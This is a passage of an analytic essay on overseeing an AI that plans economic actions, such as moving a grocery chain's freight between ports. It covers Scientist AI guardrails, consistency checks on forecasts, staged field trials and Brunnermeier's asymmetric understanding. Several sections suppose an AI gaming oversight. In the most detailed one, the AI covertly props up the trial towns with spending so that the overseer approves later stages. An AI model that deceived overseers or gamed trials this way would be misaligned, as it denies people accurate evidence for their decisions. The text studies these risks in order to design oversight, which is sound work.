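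They would train it towards a Bayesian posterior. Computing one means starting with a broad range of possible explanations, giving simpler ones more weight, and then reweighting them all by how well they account for the data. Suppose 10% of big departures cause serious job losses, and port authorities announce "no jobs at risk" before 60% of the harmful departures and 90% of the harmless ones. After such an announcement, the risk is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.81), or about 7%. A predictor that took the announcement as fact would predict 0%.

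A component called the Explainer proposes relevant facts that nobody has recorded, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. When the data contain a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. An overseer can read these proposed facts along with the forecast.

Developers must also never reward, rank or select versions of the predictor based on the effects of their answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If the real consequences become known, developers may include them as ordinary records in a later training run. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training, which is meant to remove the predictor's incentive to steer events towards whatever scores well.

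The paper also gives a mathematical version. Imagine a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictor's published forecasts. If swapping "up" and "down" throughout the future gives an equally likely world, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two worlds alike. It cannot pull the number towards 5 without pulling just as hard towards −5. It could still pull the number towards zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. How much protection this gives in a real economy depends on how many such symmetries the economy has, which the paper does not analyse.

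Finally, a guardrail compares the predicted odds of a named harm with and without the action or answer. The odds are the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action or answer if it raises the odds too much. In the table, the assumed threshold is a doubling of the odds.

| Risk if the chain stays | Risk if the chain moves | Odds multiplied by | Guardrail |
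|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 3.3 | Blocks |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0 | Blocks |
| 40% | 55% | 1.8 | Allows |

A rule based on odds tightly limits increases in rare harms but permits much larger increases in regions that are already in trouble. Here it blocks a rise of 0.2 percentage points and allows one of 15. An overseer of economic side effects would probably also want to limit the rise in percentage points. Bengio and colleagues assume that doing nothing is the safe default and say that other cases need separate analysis. A region with a 40% risk even if the chain stays looks like one of those cases.

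Small increases can also add up. The guardrail would allow ten actions that each multiply the odds of harm in one region by 1.5, but together they would raise a 4% risk to about 71%. The paper sets a separate limit for the total, but leaves the system's builders to connect the two limits. The guardrail also covers only harms its designers named in advance.

### The safety bound

The guardrail fails if the predictor's estimates of harm are too low. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of the named harm, under the ideal posterior, by more than the total limit. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces such a predictor.

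The paper groups all possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Before training, some share of the predictors in each group is dangerous. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest of these shares multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase the share in any group. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance is at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the paper concedes that nobody can directly compute the real ones in practice. The proof is only a few lines of algebra, so the strength of the result depends on its two assumptions.

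The case for rarity is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that fails on 100 risky turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. This figure is only meant as an illustration.

One error might be enough to cause harm at the port. A predictor that outputs 5% when it should output 12% gets the move approved, and by the same reasoning 1% of predictors might make that error. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones, so a single port move may well fall outside it. A programme of 100 port moves is more like the chatbot case, but the errors would hardly be independent, because one mistaken idea about how employers behave would lower all 100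 estimates.

The other assumption is that training does not favour dangerous predictors. Since nothing in training depends on consequences, they could become more common only by accident, if some feature that training does favour went along with underestimating harm. This argument seems fairly convincing for deliberate deception, which is a very specific pattern that nothing rewards, but less so for a convenient simplification that happens to understate job losses. The paper suggests testing the assumptions by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare if it found many, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

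### Harms that the evidence does not reveal

The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the posterior, not the truth, so if the data give no sign of a hazard, even an ideal predictor will miss it and still qualify as safe. Bengio and colleagues state both exclusions, which are reasonable in an argument about hidden goals. But Hayek's argument suggests that missing evidence may be most of the problem for economic side effects.

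More data of the usual kind may not help. Suppose the records cover only temporary falls in freight, during which employers kept their crews. One explanation is that employers always keep them, which would leave the risk at 4% whether the chain moves or stays. Another is that they keep crews only when they expect the freight to return, which would make the risk 40% if the chain left for good. Both fit the records equally well, so the data cannot shift the weight between them. If the preference for simplicity gives the "always" explanation 95% of the weight, the predictor reports

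0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%.

A thousand more temporary falls would not change this number. The odds rise by only about 48%, so the guardrail allows the move even if the true risk is 40%. The predictor's forecasts have all been honest, but an overseer would learn more by asking for a separate forecast under each explanation, because a 5% chance of a 40% risk is worth investigating.

The design also requires that every causal mechanism at work in the future has already operated in the past. This is a safe assumption in physics, but in economics Lucas's warning applies unless the predictor has learned why employers act as they do.

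### Objections and replies

Outside science and mathematics, most training text consists of claims, so a predictor might never learn to judge the facts behind them. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor must estimate the truth of every claim it tries to explain, and that a single fact often explains many claims. They treat this as a premise that still needs testing. Port economies would be a hard test, since much of the writing about them comes from companies, unions and port authorities with something to gain.

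The predictor's answers might also leave out information it has learned. According to the paper, the predictor has to reason through statements in ordinary language, and a plausible but false rationale would be inconsistent with its other probabilities and increase its training loss. The paper acknowledges that this is a partial answer, because a network could encode beliefs that it can't express in words, but argues that the safety bound doesn't require a full solution.

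When a forecast can affect its own outcome, the predictor treats publication as an action and estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. If several forecasts are correct, as in the bank-run example, code outside the predictor would choose between them using a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer one. If no forecast is correct, as in the shortage example, the code can choose the one closest to being correct.

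Another worry is that a capable predictor will learn to make the world easier to predict. Consequence-invariant training addresses this, but it means developers can't choose between versions by their errors after deployment. If they kept whichever version had done best on the ports it advised, they would partly be selecting for self-fulfilling forecasts. An overseer can still look at the track record, but this problem is a good reason to want tests that don't depend on outcomes.

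### Checking forecasts against each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing whether an AI's answers are consistent with each other when nobody can tell whether any one of them is right. They began with chess programs, which already play far better than people. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. Yet when they did this to 200,000 such positions, Leela Chess Zero changed its evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of them. Even a beginner can see that at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong. A search aimed at finding failures found up to nine times more of the serious ones than random sampling did.

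They then gave forecasting questions to two language models of the time. The table shows how often the answers broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
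| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Telling GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question cut its failures on opposites from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### A port forecast that breaks the rules

Suppose an overseer asks a predictor three questions in separate sessions. The predictor gives a 5% chance that unemployment will rise if the chain moves, 4% if the chain stays, and 9% overall. The chain must either move or stay, so the overall chance has to lie between 4% and 5%. At least one of the three forecasts is wrong, and the overseer knows this two years before the outcome.

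A trader could exploit the error if each forecast were the price of a bet that pays $100 when unemployment rises, with a refund for any bet whose condition isn't met. The trader would sell the overall bet for $9 and buy the other two for $5 and $4.

| What happens | Overall bet | "If it moves" bet | "If it stays" bet | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, unemployment rises | −$91 | +$95 | Refund | $4 |
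| Moves, no rise | +$9 | −$5 | Refund | $4 |
| Stays, unemployment rises | −$91 | Refund | +$96 | $5 |
| Stays, no rise | +$9 | Refund | −$4 | $5 |

A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it fits some consistent probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on this theorem.

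The three answers can legitimately differ only if the predictor expects people to react to each answer as it comes out, because the answers may then describe different futures. Fluri and colleagues warn that their method does not handle forecasts that affect what they predict, so the overseer should ask for all three answers on the assumption that nobody will act on them.

### How large a violation is

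Forecasts from a language model vary a little from one session to the next, so an overseer needs to know how large a violation is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured it by the profit a trader could guarantee. Their trader bets against a simulated market whose prices move with each purchase, which keeps the profit finite. If a forecaster gives *p* and *q* for two wordings of one question, the guaranteed profit is

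−2 ln(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

They count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what a forecaster gets for giving the only two candidates in an election 50% and 60% chances of winning. For the port, answering 5% in one wording and 12% in another gives a score of 0.016, a failure. Answers of 50% and 57% are also seven points apart but give only 0.005. The measure is stricter with small probabilities, which suits an overseer worried about rare harms. But 5% and 10% give 0.009 and pass, even though one is twice the other, so such an overseer should use a lower threshold.

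Paleka and colleagues tested several language models against ten rules, using questions from forecasting platforms and others they generated from news articles. On the platform questions, the reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites, 56% on rewordings and 47% on the rule in the port example.

They also tested whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. Across the forecasters, total violation correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with it at 0.55 and 0.38, so the relationship may exist largely because better models do better at everything. The most informative rule, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, was that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. The rule in the port example was a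 poor guide to accuracy, at 0.20 and −0.11, although breaking it still proves that at least one number is wrong.

Paleka and colleagues built a program that replaces inconsistent answers with the ones the trader would bet on, so that 5% and 12% both become 7.8%. The program made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent on the rules it enforced, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Andrews reports that it may work better to train for accuracy and let consistency follow. In a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, a model trained on the outcomes of its forecasts also became more consistent, without being trained for consistency.

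Newer tests cover more than a fixed list of rules. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models 14 overlapping questions about returns for each share and date, then calculated the largest profit that any combination of bets could guarantee. This profit equals the minimum amount by which at least one forecast would have to change to make the whole set consistent. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more consistent models were usually more accurate.

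Answers were less consistent when questions linked two shares or several days, or included a news headline. Irrelevant details could increase inconsistency tenfold. A port request is full of linked questions and background detail, so an overseer should run the checks on the request itself rather than rely on a good result from simpler questions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes an adversary that searches for violations, which would make it harder for a model to pass by learning a standard list of checks.

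### Consistent and still wrong

The predictor could repair the port forecasts in more than one way. Suppose the chain is equally likely to move or stay. The predictor could keep the 5% risk if the chain moves and the 4% risk if it stays, and lower the overall risk from 9% to 4.5%. Or it could keep the 9% and the 4%, and raise the 5% to 14%. Both sets of forecasts are consistent with the rules of probability, but moving adds one percentage point of risk in the first and ten in the second.

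Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. A predictor that has no information about the cold store can also answer every question about the port consistently, and so can a dishonest one that has the information but answers as if the store did not exist. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might expose lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may be true of a weak forecaster, but an AI that understands a port better than its overseer could probably lie about it consistently.

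Scientist AI would be especially likely to pass these checks, because its training works by removing inconsistencies. If it failed one, that would be useful evidence that its answers are still far from the posterior. But the predictor that reports 5.8% because its records contain only temporary falls in freight could pass all of them. Somebody has to get new evidence, for instance by surveying the port's employers, to find out whether 5.8% or 40% is nearer the truth.

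## Staged deployment: two field experiments and a pricing-software rollout

Staged deployment is the most direct way to learn how employers respond to a permanent loss of freight, because the overseer can see what happens at a few ports before deciding about the rest. But if dockers who lose their jobs at one port take jobs that people in the next town would otherwise have got, comparing the two towns will mislead the overseer about both.

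A spillover is an effect on people or places that did not receive the intervention. Experiments in France and Kenya show that a trial can measure spillovers if its designers plan for them. German petrol stations adopted pricing software without a plan to measure spillovers, and estimates of the software's effects have varied considerably.

### Randomising twice

In an ordinary randomised trial, a lottery decides who receives the intervention, and researchers compare those people with everyone else. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies, which employers will fill whether or not a programme teaches half of the job seekers to write better applications. If 25 of the 50 trained people and 15 of the other 50 find jobs, the programme seems to raise the chance of a job from 30% to 50%, although the same number of people would have found jobs without it.

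Two-level randomisation can reveal this:

1. The researchers divide the country into areas large enough to contain most spillovers.
2. A lottery decides what share of people in each area will receive the intervention. In some areas the share is zero.
3. Within each area, another lottery decides which people receive it.
4. The researchers compare untreated people in the treated areas with people in the zero areas. Neither group received anything, so any difference beyond chance is a spillover.
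5. They compare treated people with people in the zero areas, which gives the full effect on those who were treated.
6. They average the two effects, weighted by the number of people in each group, to get the effect on the whole area.

In a similar town without the programme, 40% of job seekers find work. In the town with the programme, 50% of the trained job seekers and 30% of the others find work, so the average effect is zero.

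### Job-search help in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that used this design in 235 local labour markets. The researchers formed 47 groups of five similar areas, and a lottery within each group decided which area would have 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible graduates offered help finding work. Graduates were eligible if they were under 30 and had been out of work or underemployed for at least six months. Private agencies offered the selected graduates weekly meetings with a caseworker, and earned most of their fee only if the person found a lasting job and kept it. About a third of those offered help accepted.

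Eight months later, unemployed graduates who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than other graduates in the same areas. But those other graduates were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in the zero areas. Graduates offered help were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than those in the zero areas, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported the 2.5-point difference as the programme's effect.

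Crépon and colleagues also estimated that for every 1,000 people who accepted the help, 36 found stable jobs because of the programme, while 48 of the 2,300 untreated graduates around them missed out on one. The margin of error is wide enough that the true net effect could easily be zero or somewhat positive. Comparing people only within the treated areas would have given an estimate of 57 jobs gained.

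Displacement was worst in high-unemployment areas during the recession, where untreated graduates were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find stable work. Elsewhere the effect was indistinguishable from zero. An overseer who had tried the programme first in a prosperous city might have seen no displacement.

The experiment could not establish whether displacement grew as more graduates were offered help. Eligible graduates were only about 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than ten percentage points. Crépon and colleagues also had no data on job seekers without degrees, who may have lost jobs to the graduates too.

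### Cash transfers in Kenya

In Kenya, the spillovers helped people. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied 653 villages where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. A lottery assigned 33 of the villages' districts to a "high" group and 35 to a "low" group. A second lottery chose two-thirds of the villages in each high district and one-third in each low district. Every household with a thatched roof in the chosen villages received the money. In the peak year, the transfers were worth about 16% of the treated villages' annual output.

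No group had a share of zero, so Egger and colleagues also used distance. They compared places by how much money the lotteries had sent to nearby villages, and found that most effects stayed within two kilometres. They had registered in advance their method for choosing that distance, which was a useful precaution because one of them, Paul Niehaus, had co-founded GiveDirectly.

Simply comparing treated villages with untreated ones would have missed the effect on local businesses, because people spent their money across village boundaries and revenue rose in both groups. Annual revenue per household was about $30 lower in treated villages, a difference well within the margin of error. Once Egger and colleagues counted the money that nearby villages received, they estimated that revenue had risen by $322 per household in treated villages and $237 in untreated ones, or 65% and 48%. (These figures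 adjust for Kenya's lower prices.)

Households that received nothing also benefited. Their spending rose by 13%, about as much as recipients' spending, mostly because they earned more in wages. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of transfers raised local output by about $2.50.

The experiment also tested whether so much new money would push up prices, as an AI might well have predicted. Fieldworkers recorded the prices of 70 products in 61 markets every month. The transfers raised prices by 0.1% on average, and Egger and colleagues can rule out an average rise above about 0.2%. Even in the months with the largest transfers, the rise was probably below 1%.

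They tentatively suggest that businesses had spare capacity. Many consisted of one person, and the average non-farm business had only 1.9 customers an hour, so it could sell more without hiring anyone. If every region in Kenya received as much money, that spare capacity might run out. The money also came from foreign donors, whereas a national scheme would have to be funded through taxes or borrowing, which could reduce spending elsewhere.

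### Effects that reach every region

Egger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a price rise that spreads evenly across the study area. They think a large one is unlikely because the price effects they found were so local.

The problem is more serious for an AI that acts nationally. Suppose it changes how freight moves in 50 of 100 regions. Those 50 regions each lose 2% of their jobs directly, and all 100 lose 1% because the change raises fuel prices across the country. The treated regions are down 3% and the others 1%, so the comparison shows a loss of 2% in the treated regions. If every region started with the same number of jobs, that accounts for only half of the jobs lost nationally.

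Adding regions doesn't help, because the shared 1% still cancels out. Two-level randomisation doesn't help either if the effect also reaches the areas with a share of zero. The overseer could compare the whole country with its own past or with other countries, but then a recession or an election could explain the difference. For these effects, the overseer still depends mainly on forecasts and economic models.

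### How small an effect a trial can find

Even an effect that stays within a region can be too small to detect, because employment varies between regions for many other reasons. Suppose that employment growth over two years has a standard deviation of 5% across regions, and a lottery assigns *n* regions to the action and *n* to the comparison group. The smallest effect that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about

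(1.96 + 0.84) × 5% × √(2/*n*).

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of trials in which there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection.

| Regions per arm | Smallest effect found with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% |
| 50 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% |
| 390 | 1.0% |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many regions. With 50 regions per arm, the trial has only a 17% chance of detecting a 1% loss of jobs, or 2,000 jobs in a region with 200,000.

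A first stage that moves all the freight in a few places is therefore much more informative than one that moves a little of it everywhere. Suppose that losing all of the grocery chain's freight would reduce a port region's jobs by 3%. A trial with 44 regions per arm could probably detect that. If the chain moved only a tenth of its freight from each region and the effect shrank in proportion, the trial would need about 4,400 regions per arm.

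With a single port, the overseer has only one treated region, so even with a large comparison group, the smallest detectable effect is about 14% of the region's jobs. If adjusting for each region's past growth halved the standard deviation of the unexplained variation, that limit would fall to 7%, but a 7% job loss would still be severe for most regions.

An overseer can detect an effect more easily by measuring something closer to the AI's action. If a port employs 1,000 people in a region with 50,000 workers, a loss of 200 port jobs is a 20% fall in port employment but only 0.4% of the region's jobs. The overseer could easily see the loss in the port's payroll records but would have almost no chance of detecting it in regional statistics. To estimate the effect on regional unemployment, the overseer would still have to forecast how many other businesses would suffer and how many dockers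 would find new work.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Software that uses machine learning to set fuel prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Petrol stations there must report every price change to a public authority, so researchers had detailed price records. But nobody had recorded which stations used the software, and it hadn't been assigned to stations at random.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Their 2021 working paper explains the method. They measured how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other.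 About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017, when the software was arriving.

Stations with better managers might both adopt the software and earn more, so a simple comparison could exaggerate its effect. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters probably subsidised the software. This works only if a brand's decision affects its stations' margins solely through their use of the software. If a brand changed its general pricing policy at the same time, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of that change.

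They then looked at margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. Margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, when both did. Prices in those markets rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

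Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a town had adopted the software. An overseer would have found no increase by testing it at one station in each town, however long the trial, or at both stations for six months. Either trial would have supported a national rollout that then raised fuel prices.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) first estimated 28% for markets where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarised a later version with an estimate of almost 40% for markets where all two or three stations adopted. That version used four measures of behaviour and counted only about 20% of stations as adopters. A notice for a 2024 talk by Ershov at MSI, a marketing research institute, gave 30%. The estimated average increase among all adopters also rose, from 9% in the 2021 paper to about 15% in the 2023 summary. The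 finding that margins rise only when all the stations in these small markets adopt has been more stable, and also appears in the 2024 article.

The cause is harder to establish. When both stations used the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable, a form of collusion without an agreement. The year's delay fits this explanation. But *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, so high margins alone don't prove collusion.

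It also matters whether rivals bought the same program. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. A shared supplier could use information from all its customers to coordinate prices, and a regulator would treat that differently from separate programs that learned to match each other. Clark and Ershov note that the data don't show which program each station used, and they recommend that competition authorities carry out a census. A simple register of adopters in 2017 would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

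### A staged rule for the port

Suppose the chain's request is part of a larger plan to replace twelve small ports with one large one. The overseer could set this rule:

1. **Registered forecasts.** Before each stage, the AI gives an outside body its forecasts for a port that the chain leaves and for one where it stays. They cover port jobs, warehouse rents and unemployment at several dates, and name the firms most likely to close. For example, the AI might forecast that a port with 1,000 jobs will lose 150 to 250 of them within a year if the chain leaves.
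2. **A comparison group.** A lottery picks two ports for the chain to leave completely, and the other ten serve as the comparison. The AI can't choose the two sturdiest ports, and the lottery also reduces its incentive to misreport, much as in a decision market.
3. **A waiting period.** The next stage begins no sooner than two years later, because the AI's forecast of unemployment covers two years.
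4. **A condition for reversal.** The chain brings its freight back if a port loses over 300 more jobs than the comparison ports do on average. Until the overseer approves the next stage, the chain keeps paying for its old berths and storage.

The overseer also needs a rule for when to proceed. "Continue unless the trial finds significant harm" is a poor rule because it rewards trials too small to detect harm. Suppose the overseer would tolerate losing less than 2% of regional jobs, and a trial has 50 regions per arm. If the true loss is 2%, the action would continue 48% of the time under this rule.

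A stricter rule would let the action continue only if the trial shows with 95% confidence that the loss is below 2%. This rule lets an action with a 2% loss continue only 5% of the time, but it also stops a harmless one 36% of the time. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the harm would be hard to undo, the stricter rule seems right. Two ports are far too few to satisfy it for regional jobs, so the overseer would have to apply it to port jobs and rely on the AI's registered forecasts for the rest.

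Those forecasts make a small stage more informative. If the AI forecast a loss of 150 to 250 jobs and the ports lost 20, the overseer should hesitate despite the smaller loss, because the AI has misunderstood something about how these ports work. If the AI understates the harm to get the first stage approved, the outcome may reveal this before the second stage begins. But two ports without a disaster provide very little evidence about rare disasters, since even 300 harmless actions rule out only a risk above about 1% per action.

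### Thresholds that appear only at scale

The effect on the port's cold store has a threshold. Suppose the chain provides 60% of the store's business, and the store must keep 70% of its current business to cover its costs. If the chain moves a tenth of its freight, the store keeps 94% of its business. If the chain moves 40%, the store keeps 76%. Both stages look harmless, but once the chain moves more than half, the store closes and the fishermen can no longer use it either.

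The best reply is to limit the first stage to a few places but carry it out fully in each. The rule does this by having the chain leave two ports entirely. The overseer can also ask the AI to list such thresholds in advance, and check some of them by asking the cold store's owner how much business the store needs.

This doesn't reveal effects that appear only once the chain has left a certain number of ports. Dockers from the first two ports might find work at the other ten, but when the chain leaves those too, there may be no jobs left to move to. The overseer could have the chain leave several neighbouring ports together in one part of the country and a single port in another, which is a small version of two-level randomisation. With twelve ports, this could reveal a large difference but not measure it precisely. It also could not show what happens when rival chains do the same, just as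 a trial at one petrol station per town could not show what happens when both stations in a town adopt the software.

### Slow effects

The right waiting period depends on the effect, which the overseer doesn't yet understand. An eight-month trial would have missed the harm in Germany, which took about a year to appear, and would have shown a benefit in France that had disappeared by twelve months.

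Three two-year stages take six years, during which the chain pays for berths it doesn't use and shoppers wait for any savings. Whenever the company replaces the AI during that time, the new version should register its own forecasts.

The overseer should let early signs, such as warehouse rents, stop a rollout sooner, but should not shorten the wait when those signs match the AI's forecasts. In Germany, margins showed no effect for a year, so good early figures would have been misleading there.

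### Steps that cannot be undone

Bringing the freight back won't reopen a cold store whose owner has sold the building, or return crane drivers who have moved away. A condition based on job losses may trigger only after the damage is permanent. The overseer can reduce this risk by basing the condition on earlier warnings, such as a firm giving notice on its lease, and by having the chain pay vulnerable firms to stay open during the trial.

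These protections also change what the trial measures. Lucas's warning applies here too, because employers who know that the freight may return have a reason to keep their crews, as they did during temporary falls in the past. A subsidized cold store won't close. The trial would measure the effects of a temporary, cushioned departure, and the overseer would have to guess how much worse a permanent one would be. Similarly, the Kenyan households knew they would receive no further money, so the experiment is weak evidence about a permanent income.

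This seems to be the hardest problem for the rule, because the safer the trial is, the less it resembles the real action. One compromise is to leave a single port permanently and announce that the departure is permanent, after compensating the people most likely to lose from it. The overseer would learn how employers respond when they don't expect the freight back, but the trial might do lasting damage to one town. If that risk is unacceptable, the overseer has a good reason to doubt that the chain should leave all twelve ports.

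### An AI that behaves differently in a trial

An AI can do well in a trial and badly afterwards without any dishonesty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's offices than the first had. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues note that users could easily manipulate it. A trial among cooperative customers is weak evidence of how an AI will cope with people who try to exploit it, so an overseer should include some difficult sites early.

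An AI may also change by learning. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. This would catch a program that already does so, but if the German programs took a year to learn this behavior from real rivals, a test on a newly installed copy would have found nothing. The overseer would have to repeat the test on copies that had been running for some time.

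A dishonest AI is a greater danger. The chain's AI knows which two ports it has pulled out of and when the measurements take place. If it wants the next stage approved, it could send other business to those two towns during the waiting period, for instance by buying more from local suppliers, and stop once it has permission. The ports would lose few jobs, and its forecast of mild effects would come true.

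The overseer can make this harder by requiring a record of all the chain's spending in each region and treating any unexplained increase as a failed trial. The outside body can collect its own figures and keep measuring the first two ports during the later stages, so that a sudden decline there stops the rollout. An AI that wanted to deceive the overseer would then have to keep supporting those towns until the last stage, which costs money and leaves more evidence. Once the chain has left all twelve ports and the cold stores have closed, the threat of reversal no longer gives the AI a reason to keep supporting the towns.

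## Brunnermeier's 2026 proposals for markets people cannot read

An overseer who has run a trial still has to interpret the results. If an AI understands the economy much better than its overseer does, it may act for reasons that nobody can follow, even from a complete record of its actions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) considers how regulators and central banks could protect an economy in that situation. He wrote the paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, a yearly meeting of central bankers hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Several of his remedies for finance would also suit an overseer of the port move, because they work whether or not the AI's forecast is right.

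### Information and understanding

Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a particular question. By this definition, people understand something if learning more correct detail about how it works would not change their answer by more than an agreed tolerance. The question has to include the changes in circumstances under which the answer must still hold.

A forecaster who has seen only how dock employers respond to temporary falls in freight understands those dips, because learning what it costs to train a crew would barely change the forecast for next month's. But the forecaster doesn't understand permanent departures, because the same detail would greatly change the forecast for one. Nothing can finally prove that someone understands, since new detail could still show that they don't.

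Economists usually study asymmetric information, where one side knows more facts but both describe the world in the same terms. Two bond traders, for example, can disagree about the chance of an interest-rate rise and still agree on what a rise would be. The cold store's owner knows that the store will close without the chain. The overseer doesn't know this, but could find out with a telephone call.

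Brunnermeier uses "asymmetric understanding" to describe a situation in which one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the second side's best available picture of the first is systematically wrong. Giving the second side more facts may not correct that picture. For example, an AI might judge a port risky because of a pattern across thousands of lease and freight figures that matches no human concept. Even if the AI handed over every figure, the overseer still wouldn't know why the port looked risky. But the AI may predict the overseer rather well, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including regulators' speeches and past decisions.

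An AI doesn't gain this advantage just by being hard to explain. An erratic program can be impossible to explain and still understand nothing, and if two trading programs cannot understand each other, neither has this advantage over the other.

### Move 37 and aspirin

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. AlphaGo had no extra information, since both players knew the rules and could see the whole board. Brunnermeier argues that it wasn't just looking further ahead with ideas that human players shared, because experts would then have recognised the move's logic as soon as they traced it. The asymmetry between AlphaGo and the experts disappeared once the experts had worked out the logic.

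An overseer who blocks everything that looks like a mistake would have blocked move 37, but approving every puzzling move will let real mistakes through. The result of a Go game soon provides some evidence about whether a move was good, whereas the overseer in the port case would have to wait two years.

Brunnermeier's other example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Doctors learned its effects from clinical observation and statistics, and used it for seven decades before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971. His explanation didn't change how they prescribed it. They could manage without one for three reasons. The drug's effects were stable, so old trial results stayed valid. A drug does not adapt to being tested or fabricate evidence about itself. It also acts in a limited number of ways, which a finite set of trials can cover.

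An AI agent may have none of these properties. Brunnermeier thinks approval of an AI product should be provisional, because each update changes what the regulator approved. An overseer who wants to rely on trials could also require the chain to use the same version of its AI at every stage. The AI would then stay the same between stages, as aspirin does, but it could still recognise a trial and behave differently in it.

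### An AI's account of itself

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound to tell the truth. Brunnermeier argues that an AI's account of itself is cheap talk unless some mechanism makes it in the AI's interest to be honest.

In the standard theory of delegation, an employer doesn't know how skilled a worker is or how hard the worker tries, but can often design a contract under which the worker does best by revealing this information. With an AI, the overseer doesn't know the decision rule itself. The AI may be unable to report that rule even if it has no reason to lie, because its explanation is another output of the same opaque process. Monitoring an AI also helps less than monitoring a human worker, since the overseer may not be able to interpret what they see.

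This seems right about explanations but too pessimistic about forecasts. A scoring rule or a contest between AIs can reward an accurate forecast of 5% without anyone following the reasoning, and Bengio and colleagues want a separate predictor with nothing to gain from lying. An explanation like "the risk is low because other tenants are waiting" is harder to score, but the overseer can test it by varying the inputs, one of the checks Brunnermeier recommends. If the AI's forecast stays at 5% after someone removes the waiting tenants from its data, they probably weren't the main reason for it.

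### The Lucas critique with AI agents

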